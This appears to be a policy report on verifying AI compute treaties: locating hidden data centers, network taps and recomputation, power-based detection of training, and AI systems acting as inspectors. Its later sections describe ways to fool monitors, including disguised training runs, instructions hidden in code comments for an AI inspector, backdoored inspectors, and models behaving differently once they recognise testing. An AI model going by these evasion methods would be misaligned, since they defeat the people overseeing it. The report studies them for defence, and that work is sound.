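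When Koopmanschap and Barten did their accounting, Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites in 2025, and by December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. These percentages are a poor guide to the chance of finding a secret site, because most of the owners were not hiding their sites. Epoch usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or a building permit and then uses satellite images to confirm the details.

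The 10 MW floor also rests on little evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten take it from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a tool to recognize data centers. The tool recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

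The size and cooling needs of data centers give good reason to expect a floor somewhere near that level. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers of a kind usually found in the US on buildings many times larger. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. The MIRI treaty draft gives much the same estimates.

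Some larger sites are also hard to recognize, even when nobody meant to conceal them. Standard Amazon data centers lack the obvious outdoor cooling fans that analysts mainly look for, yet Epoch notes that a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in less space.

Electricity records can help where images are ambiguous. A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and metal smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. A search for loads as small as 100 kilowatts, the draw of a 100-chip cluster, would also turn up many ordinary businesses. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in a utility's records at all. Scher and Thiergart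 put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW and point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than that.

Financial and supplier records can help find undeclared data centers regardless of what the buildings look like. A data center needs many specialized parts besides chips, and suppliers may keep records of who bought them. Banks could report unusually large purchases, as American banks already report suspected money laundering. These records are less helpful when buyers place many small orders. Dealers in the Chinese market for smuggled chips described customers who bought 200 or 300 chips at a time.

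People can reveal a site that has no visible sign. Human sources have a good record in arms control. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002 and that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons program. Governments can also pay for information. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and three people who exposed misconduct at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined government could stop its employees from contacting anyone, so they suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person.

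Secrets are harder to keep when more people share them. Suppose each insider independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting a secret site in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 64 percent with 50 insiders and 10 percent with five. In a small military project, where everyone has passed a security check and fears punishment, the chance per person could be much lower than 2 percent.

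Challenge inspections let the parties follow up on a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can begin one within 12 hours of giving notice and the accused state has no right to refuse, although no member has ever requested one. Inspectors inside a building can recognize even a small cluster, but they cannot visit every building, so the other methods have to shorten the list of suspected sites first. The MIRI draft allows 20 visits a year, which would cover 80 percent of a list of 25 sites but only 2 percent of a list of 1,000.

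### Combining the methods

Several mediocre detection methods can be effective in combination. Suppose three independent methods each have a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden site within a year. The chance that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 78 percent.

The independence condition is essential. Suppose instead that half of all hidden sites are too well concealed for any of the three methods to find, and that each method finds 80 percent of the rest. Each method still finds 40 percent of all hidden sites, but together they find 99.2 percent of the easy half and none of the hard half, or about 50 percent overall. A fourth method that also missed the hard half would add almost nothing.

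Satellites and aircraft have the same limitation because both show only the outside of a building. Customs, financial and supplier records all work badly for chips bought before the authorities were tracking them closely. Koopmanschap and Barten regard satellite images and power records as independent, since a data center that looks like an ordinary building may still use an unusual amount of electricity. That seems right for owners who are not hiding their data centers. But a government that wants to cheat knows about both methods and will try to defeat both, so if one is unlikely to detect a data center, the other probably is too. Combining satellites, purchase records and human sources should work better, because hiding a building from view does not remove old purchase records or stop employees from reporting it.

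The three independent methods have a 78 percent chance of finding the site within a year, but 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the chance of discovery is spread evenly over the year, the methods have only about an 11 percent chance of finding the site in that time. Large data centers take a long time to build, however. If the same methods work equally well on a site under construction, and construction takes 18 months, the chance of finding it before it opens is about 90 percent. Inspectors should therefore look mainly for building work and large purchases, while they still have months to act.

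A cheat could avoid large building projects by dividing the chips among small sites, but each extra site adds to the risk of exposure. If each of ten sites independently had a 10 percent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. That discovery might lead them to the rest through shared suppliers or staff. Dividing the chips helps the cheat only if smaller sites are much harder to find, which may well be true of sites below 10 MW.

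Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that undeclared sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if their owners do not conceal them. Even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if concealed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as sites shrink, this search will fail before the other parts of the regime do, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and there are more ordinary buildings to check. By contrast, a register that tracks each chip from the factory works much the same way for 100 chips as for 100,000.

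The harm a missed site could do depends on the size of training run the parties fear. If that is 10^26 operations, inspectors could overlook a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s for years without disaster. But the same cluster could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in only 29 days. The draft also requires owners to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts, so nobody could enforce that rule by satellite. Inspectors would have to rely on records of who bought the chips and on people willing to report where they went.

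## Checking what declared data centers compute

Inspectors can use a register of chips to find out where computing capacity is. To learn what the chips are doing, they also need a record of the work that the operator cannot secretly alter, and a way to test that record without rerunning everything. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposes a system for this. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which two rival governments each work closely with their own companies, and one wants to hide forbidden work while the other wants to steal secrets during inspections. The equipment has to fit existing data centers and ideally cost less than 1 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

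### One check from start to finish

Suppose an operator declares that a group of servers is answering customers' questions with an approved model. A check on that claim would run as follows:

1. A customer's question reaches the servers over an optical fiber, and the answer leaves the same way. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, captures both.
2. The tap computes a *hash* of each batch of traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that works like a fingerprint. Anyone with the same data gets the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the hash to the data.
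3. Only the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of which job each stretch of traffic belongs to. If the operator alters the traffic later, it will no longer match the hashes.
4. At any later time, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator must then feed the matching traffic into a sealed computer room inside the data center, with the details needed to repeat the job, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
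5. Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, run the declared job again, and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check whether the job followed the rules, for example whether it used an approved model.
6. These computers belong to different parties. If they reach the same verdict, a short result goes to both sides.

An operator who cannot produce traffic that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the repeated job gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers in the sealed room get different answers, no result leaves the room. Cankaya wants an investigation in both of these unclear cases but leaves its form to negotiators. It would probably start with a visit by inspectors, who would examine the taps and cables and take suspect parts to a laboratory.

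The two sides would have to agree on that procedure in advance, because a software bug can look just like cheating. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation, but if they accepted every mismatch as a bug, a cheater would always have an excuse.

### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Neither government would rely on a processor that its rival had made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its transistors. This adds no parts and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

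Under the MIRI design, both sides therefore need to trust only parts simple enough to inspect. The most important is an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it under a microscope. When the inspectors' tap sends out hashes, a splitter gives the operator an identical copy. The operator computes the same hashes independently and can confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

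The sealed room works on the same principle. It holds at least three sets of computers from separate supply chains, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Every set receives the same data, and nothing leaves the room until their outputs match. Each side needs to trust only its own set, because a rival's sabotaged computer would produce a different output and block the result.

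Recomputing AI work takes powerful chips, which are so complex that no one can guarantee they haven't been sabotaged. Each side can still use ordinary AI chips if a small, simple computer controls them and withholds the answer that the operator recorded, because a sabotaged chip can't produce a false match without that answer.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway for a data center's links to the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and overwrites technical details in each packet that could carry a hidden message. Some of these details have to be random, and whoever picked the random numbers could hide a message in them. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months'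 work by a small group of engineers. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the speed of a large data center link, but the gateway as a whole still needs testing on real hardware.

These designs work best if recomputation gives exactly the original answer. AI chips round off numbers as they calculate, so the same job can give slightly different results on another machine, or even on the same machine when it handles a different number of requests at once. If inspectors accept small differences, someone could hide undeclared information in them and send it out of the data center. For a cluster of 200,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

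Operators can fix this by logging the details that affect rounding or by using software that always rounds the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek released such software in 2026, reportedly with little loss of speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* instead measures how well an approved computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry.

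### How many records to sample

Repeating every job would take about as much computing as the original work, so inspectors have to sample. Suppose that a cheat passes off *n* forbidden workloads as permitted ones, and that inspectors sample each with probability *f*. If the draws are independent and recomputation exposes every forbidden workload in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is:

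1 − (1 − f)^n

The reasoning is the same as for independent ways of finding a hidden site.

For example, suppose inspectors recompute only one workload in 10,000, and a forbidden training run leaves one false record every second. After an hour, the run has left 3,600 false records, and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of having detected it. After a day, it has left 86,400, and the chance is 99.98 percent. Inspectors would almost certainly detect a 29-day run within the first two days.

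Larger data centers do not necessarily need more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding a false record if one record in 1,000 is false, however many records there are. Sampling is much less likely to catch a short violation. A single forbidden job has only a one in 10,000 chance of being included in those 3,200 checks, so this method suits rules about large training runs better than rules about dangerous individual requests.

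The need for secrecy also puts a cheating government at a disadvantage. Someone who attacks a system openly can try again after every failure, but a government that wants to stay in the agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating with checks that each have a modest chance of catching it, provided that the government would lose more by being caught than it would gain by cheating.

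The formula applies only to work that left a record. This is a large gap, because no amount of sampling will find a job that the taps missed.

### Checking a training run

That gap is a particular problem for training. A tap at the edge of a data center copies questions and answers, but most of the traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, and would not detect a hidden run directly. A government with physical control of the building might try to remove the results some other way.

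To check training itself, inspectors need either a sealed perimeter around the entire training cluster or taps on its internal links, which carry far more data than its external links. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of edge taps at under 0.01 percent of the data center's cost. Taps on internal traffic would probably have to be phased in.

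In *proof of training*, the developer shows that a finished model came from the run it declared. One way is to save snapshots of the weights during training and commit to the snapshots and the training data with hashes. Inspectors then choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat the training steps from one snapshot, and check whether they arrive at the next. This can expose a false account of how a model was trained, but it cannot reveal a second model that the developer never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists as unsolved the problem of recognizing code and data prepared specially to pass partial checks of this kind.

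A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need for the sealed room. It is a mathematical proof that a computation took place as described, and it reveals nothing else about the data. However, these proofs are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took about 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or word fragments.

Sampling makes even this useful for inference on models of that size. If an operator with 200,000 chips set aside 100 of them to produce proofs, and no proof failed for a day, a verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. Proofs of training are further from practical use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature.

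### Measuring power

Chips use electricity whenever they compute, whether or not anyone records the work. Inspectors could clamp their own meter to a power cable and collect evidence that does not pass through the operator's software. Three studies from late 2026 tested how useful this evidence is.

One check uses a data center's power record to estimate how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden computation that such a record cannot rule out when the operator is trying to disguise it. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic, which is possible because some other types run faster. Power records limit hidden computation so poorly because they measure energy, and the energy used per operation varied by a factor of about 25 across the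 kinds of work tested.

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favors the cheater at once. An actual schedule of work that the team constructed hid at least 0.41 of capacity. With the most information and the tightest restrictions, including the power to rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, inspectors could lower the bound to 0.059. The measurements came from A100 chips running short calculations. The team read the energy use from the chip's built-in counter and assumed a perfect external meter, so a real meter might do worse.

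Even 0.059 could be too much under a strict treaty. In a declared data center with 100,000 H100s, it would equal the output of 5,900 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about 16 months for a run of 10^26 operations, but less than five days to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The fall from 1.16 to 0.059 also shows that power readings help mainly when inspectors already have good evidence about the declared work.

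In the second study, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter for a whole facility could distinguish training from inference. Conventional large-scale training repeats a cycle about once a second, in which the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Inference has no such regular cycle. The researchers wrote software that tracks the cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

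The team then tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one defeated the software. The strongest version of it escaped detection in 13 percent of runs after a day of monitoring. In small-scale training experiments, it also raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. At that rate, a 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days, which gives inspectors more time to find it by other means. But the chance of escape may not keep shrinking with each day of monitoring, since a run that evades the software one day may evade it the next for the same reason.

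All the power readings in this study came from a computer model, not a working data center. The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm.

The newest result is the most encouraging, although it comes from a single chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software only on permitted work, so that it flags anything unfamiliar. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current with a probe clamped to the supply cable of an Nvidia H200. Earlier researchers had given their software examples of both training and inference. It was 97 to 98 percent accurate on ordinary work, but it detected as little as 43 percent of some kinds of disguised training.

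The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not test whether an operator could evade the software by adjusting the disguise.

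If a large data center had a probe for each of its 100,000 chips and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could not visit a site for each one, but they could use the alarms to choose which records to recompute.

The method also needs an honest recording of permitted work for comparison. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of the recording, the software raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would notice the mistake. A recording that the operator had corrupted was worse, because the software could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips do during the recording.

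### Controls inside the chip and equipment outside it

Controls built into a chip would be the most direct way to check what it computes. A chip could count its own operations, keep a protected log, or stop when it reached a permitted total. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters for operations, data traffic and power. But Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's low-level software, so their readings would be weak evidence if a government wanted to cheat.

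| | Controls inside the chip | Network taps | Power and current sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Parts are on sale, but the full system is untested | Tests on single chips and simulated data centers |
| Tamper risk | The operator holds the chip, and its maker may be under a rival's influence | Inspectors own the tap but must guard it and stop traffic from bypassing it | Inspectors own the sensor but must guard it and the reference recording |
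| Existing chips | Few useful features, so many chips might need replacing | Technicians can add taps at the data center's edge | Technicians can add sensors |

Based on an estimate of development times that Ansari cites, on-chip meters would not be widespread until between late 2031 and 2034, even if chipmakers had started work in April 2026, when he wrote. A regime that begins before then would have to rely mostly on external equipment, and would still need it afterward for older chips.

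Ansari thinks governance hardware only needs to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, not make it impossible. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. This standard is more realistic against a state, but it works only if someone checks the evidence in time.

### What could be ready, and when

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these tools with human sources in six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so that the system still works if one fails. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain. According to the paper, cheaters could probably get around the three technical layers until there has been substantial research, testing and construction.

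Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centers, but that states could do so after about five years of serious effort, so in 2030 at the earliest. Their plan would put single-purpose monitoring devices in each data center and analyze the evidence confidentially in a shared data center that both sides check.

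The estimate is more credible than most because its assumptions are pessimistic. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must cover even secret military and intelligence work. For AI in weapons, however, they expect only limited verification even after five years.

Cankaya's target of weeks or months covers only installing the equipment, after engineers have designed and tested it. Much of the design and testing remains to be done. For example, the sealed room needs secure power and communications, and no one has settled how the two sides would install their machines in it.

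People can fill some of these gaps. Nobody can yet make hardware that reliably reveals every attempt to tamper with it, so Cankaya relies on guards, cameras and sensors. These would continuously monitor who enters a data center, which devices each person touches, the cables to the taps, and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters, sensors and seals. Teams could include people of different backgrounds who watch one another, which would make it harder for either government to plant a spy or bribe a guard. The sealed room might need only three racks of servers, so the two sides could guard it much more strictly than the rest of the building.

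A camera can show that nobody has replaced a tap or run an extra cable, but not what a chip is computing. Human inspection can therefore replace tamper-proof hardware but not recomputation. An agreement to switch off some of the parties' chips would be easier to start with, because inspectors could confirm it with seals, cameras and an ordinary power meter. If the chips stayed on for permitted work, inspectors would also need the taps and the sealed room.

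## Using AI systems as inspectors without exposing secrets

Inspectors who see enough of a data center to confirm that it follows the rules will also see things their own government could exploit. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Countries refuse inspections when the findings would help a rival attack or outbuild them. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation for why arms control is rare, because a country can ease that fear by opening more of its sites.

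### The least access that works and the most that is safe

Coe and Vaynman model a country that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, monitoring exposes the attempt with probability *d*. The rival offers concessions worth *R* for compliance and withdraws them if it learns of cheating. Success would leave the cheat better off by *G* than punishment would. Apart from a small discount for later payoffs, the country has no reason to cheat if:

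(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ pG − k

If *p* is 10 percent, *k* is 0.2, *R* is 2 and *G* is 10, for example, *d* has to be at least 33 percent. If *G* doubles to 20, *d* has to be at least 89 percent. A larger gain from cheating requires closer inspection, which is a problem for verifying AI development if governments believe that a short lead could be decisive.

Access also has an upper limit. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating does not exceed this limit. Coe and Vaynman calculate that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat.

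In Iraq, no level of access met both requirements. The country had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programs also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, so inspectors who investigated it could learn how to reach him. The United States was helping his opponents plot against him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

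Data centers hold similar secrets. Daley notes that a monitor checking the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and job details. A rival could use these to work out how fast the inspected country can mobilize its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organizes its most valuable process.

### Data centers compared with other technologies

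How much inspection conflicts with secrecy depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses of 24 weapons technologies, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

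| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | Arms control record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Easy to distinguish | Widely | Warships, aircraft | Agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Narrowly | Production of nuclear material | Agreements with intrusive inspections |
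| Hard to distinguish | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone" and predict that military AI will fall into it. They suggest that governments regulate how others use such technologies instead of who has them, although this means responding after the damage is done. Anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could be catastrophic would consider that too late.

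Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not show where data centers belong. Daley places them between missile silos and biotechnology. A data center is large and conspicuous, but one cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and soldiers. A limit on the size of every training run makes violations easier to distinguish, because inspectors don't need to know a run's purpose, but it does not protect the other secrets in the building.

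Governments could reduce that problem by keeping military and intelligence work out of declared data centers. Under the nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors similarly monitored reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. In an AI agreement, any exempt military site would have to be too small to finish a forbidden run quickly.

### What an AI inspector would do

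Coe and Vaynman also consider a third-party monitor that sees everything and reveals only whether a country is complying. This would remove the conflict if both sides trusted the monitor. But they might not trust it, because it could be biased or a rival could infiltrate it, as happened in Iraq.

An AI inspector could run inside the inspected site, read code, logs and records of workloads, and release only a verdict. The parties could examine the AI beforehand and erase its working memory afterward, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

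AI inspectors would fill a gap in the checks described earlier. Recomputation can show that a job produced the declared result, but not whether the training code contains a banned method, because judging that requires understanding the code. *Agentic Witnessing*, a system proposed in a 2026 paper of that name, gives this task to a language model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner out. The model examines the material on a verifier's behalf and issues a signed result without releasing the material.

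Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests several tasks for such systems at declared sites:

- They could screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents for banned research, and report only that a file contains, for example, a new training algorithm.
- They could check the code of large training runs for new methods. Someone who had developed a banned method on a small secret cluster would then find it hard to use on the big monitored ones.
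- They could read the questions and answers of running models to make sure that nobody was using those models for banned research.

Software companies already use AI to review code for bugs, and AI companies already run *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to catch forbidden uses of their models. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the classifier had read everything would be much harder.

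### Conditions for trusting the verdict

Both sides first need to be able to examine the AI inspector. Neither would accept a rival's commercial model without seeing its weights and knowing how it was trained. Even then, nobody can read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden trigger that makes it ignore certain code. Examination also helps a government that wants to cheat, because with its own copy of the inspector it could try thousands of disguises in private until one passed.

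Human inspectors also have to confirm that the agreed version of the AI inspector is the one running. They can compare a hash of the model file with the agreed hash, but they need to trust the computer that runs it. Using a trusted execution environment means trusting the company that made the chip, so the sealed room described earlier is a better place to run the AI inspector.

An AI inspector can review only the records it receives, so those records have to be complete. Even with perfect judgment, it would miss code that an engineer wrote on a private laptop or a job that bypassed the network taps.

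Finally, the inspector has to resist deception by the site's owner and bias from its maker. An owner could split a banned method into harmless-looking pieces, or hide instructions to the inspector in a program's comments. Scher compares disguised workloads with *jailbreaks*, inputs that trick a model or its safeguards into allowing something forbidden. A maker could train the inspector to overlook methods used by the maker's own country, or to raise alarms about a rival's military work so that human reviewers would have an excuse to read it.

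### A thousand false alarms a day

An AI monitor that reads 1,000,000 permitted records a day at one site and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes a person 15 minutes to review, the site would need 250 hours of review a day, or more than 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Over a year, the reviewers would read 365,000 permitted records.

It matters who reviews the alarms. If the operator's own staff do it, no secrets leave the company, but the other government has no reason to believe their conclusions. That government would trust its own inspectors more, though they would learn far more of the company's secrets. Staff from a neutral country might be a compromise, but they could take bribes or turn out to be spies. Reviewers can still remember what they have read even if guards stop them from carrying out documents.

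So the site should resolve as many alarms as possible without people. Scher would bring in human reviewers only when the automated check finds something that needs them. A second automated check that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms would leave 10 a day, which one person could review in two and a half hours. Reviewers would still see 3,650 innocent records a year, and the second check might also clear some real violations.

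Reviewers could also read a random sample of alarms. Suppose a cheater adds 10 forbidden records a day and the monitor flags nine of them, for a total of 1,009 alarms. Reviewers who read 50 alarms a day would have a 37 percent chance of seeing at least one real violation on the first day and a 96 percent chance within a week. They would expose about 18,000 innocent records a year instead of 365,000. As with recomputation, sampling would probably miss a single forbidden job.

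Alternatively, each government could supply its own monitor. If both have the same error rate, make mistakes independently, and must both flag a record before anyone sees it, the million records produce about one false alarm a day. But the inspected country can block every alarm by supplying a monitor that never flags anything. If either monitor can raise an alarm alone, neither country can block the other's alarms, but there are almost 2,000 false alarms a day.

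The best way to reduce false alarms may be to give the AI fewer records to read. If 99 percent of the records match a list of approved programs and models, comparing hashes can clear them. The AI then reads only the remaining 10,000 and, at the same error rate, raises 10 false alarms a day. This requires most of the site's work to be routine, which is more likely at a data center answering customers' questions than at a research laboratory.

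In Coe and Vaynman's model, more frequent false alarms also make a deal harder to sustain, because even an honest country may face punishment. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry and not count as a finding of guilt.

### Better analysis also reveals more

Even an inspector that reports only a verdict can reveal sensitive information. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that chip outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these reports with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications. It could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

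Daley fears that this will create a feedback loop. A government worried about what a rival could infer will hand over less data. The rival then becomes less sure about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use its doubts to demand a higher standard of proof. Better AI analysis can find more violations in the remaining data, but it can also find more secrets. It could therefore make agreement less likely, because the inspected government assumes the worst about what its data will reveal while the other side asks for more.

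This outcome is possible but not inevitable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces both the access inspectors need and the access that is safe to give them. A deal becomes more likely if the access needed falls faster than the access that is safe. That is most likely if the analysis happens inside the site and the site's owner can see everything that leaves.

Daley calls his version of this requirement *filterability*. The monitoring system should make it possible to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He wants the regime's technical staff to test whether information could leak through repeated questions or when combined with other data, and to limit how long they keep information. These rules would not restrict what intelligence agencies learn from their own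 sources.

Arms control offers a precedent for inspections that protect secrets. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union both worried that inspectors at missile factories would also learn about permitted missiles. American officials devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles. Coe and Vaynman consider such changes to inspections critical to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A sensor can identify a missile from a few physical features, but a banned AI training method may have no equally simple sign.

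### How much a verdict can leak

The evidence for filterability in AI is still thin. Daley cites research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six bounded verification tasks. He cautions that this research does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state, which he regards as conjecture.

*Agentic Witnessing* limits the number of questions a verifier can ask and gives a proof that this keeps leakage to about 80 bits per session. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at one session a day would take more than 200 million years. But 49 bits are enough to identify any square meter of the Earth's surface, and a single bit could reveal whether a site does military work. Limiting the amount of information leaked therefore protects model weights well but strategic facts poorly.

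An inspector can also leak secrets while giving correct verdicts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyzes a form of oversight in which AI systems question one another. In its mathematical model, small departures from honest questioning barely change the accuracy of the result, but the information disclosed in the transcript can still add up to a substantial amount. Stopping an exchange early can also reveal information. Governments that judged an AI inspector only by its accuracy could miss this kind of spying. Limiting the length of an exchange or the precision of the inspector's report might help, but either limit could also make the verdict less reliable.

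Testing can expose leaks but cannot easily rule them out. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that makes a model leak from certifying that leakage stays within a limit for every prompt in an agreed set. Treaty negotiators would want such a certificate, but testers with a limited budget can supply only examples of leaks, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exist.

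Zero-knowledge proofs would be safer, and checking them would ideally take much less time than redoing the original computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results that limit such quick checks for some computations, even when nothing needs to be secret.

### How far to rely on AI monitors

AI monitors are useful today, but nobody has shown that one can withstand a government determined to fool it. Scher notes that AI models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes tests less reliable. An AI inspector could therefore behave well during certification and differently afterward. The same problem affects the models under inspection. Developers cannot yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and attempts to remove or block dangerous skills are not robust. So an inspector cannot clear a model just because it performed poorly on a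 test of AI research skills.

Safeguards also work differently from one model to another. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested ways to stop AI agents from leaking passwords and similar credentials. One policy cut leaks by 31.3 percentage points for GPT-5.6-luna and raised its task completion by 46.9 points. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the same policy cut leaks by 10.5 points and lowered task completion by 56.3 points. These agents were not inspecting data centers, but the results suggest that governments would have to retest safeguards on each new inspector model.

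The parties could test an AI inspector by secretly planting forbidden records among the real ones. If it caught all 300 of 300 planted records, they could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. They would learn much less about how often it missed violations disguised in ways the testers had not thought of. A more capable AI system might also write code that the inspector could not understand.

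These weaknesses matter less if the AI inspector only chooses which records to examine more closely. Recomputation or random sampling may still catch a violation it misses, and a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a diplomatic crisis. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary, and calls for more research and testing, including work that both countries trust.

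An agreement's terms also affect how much it depends on AI judgment. A limit on the size of training runs requires little judgment, because inspectors mainly need to measure how much computing took place. A ban on research requires much more, because someone has to decide whether an idea is new and whether it would make general-purpose AI more capable. The evidence for those decisions is in the code and notes that companies most want to protect.

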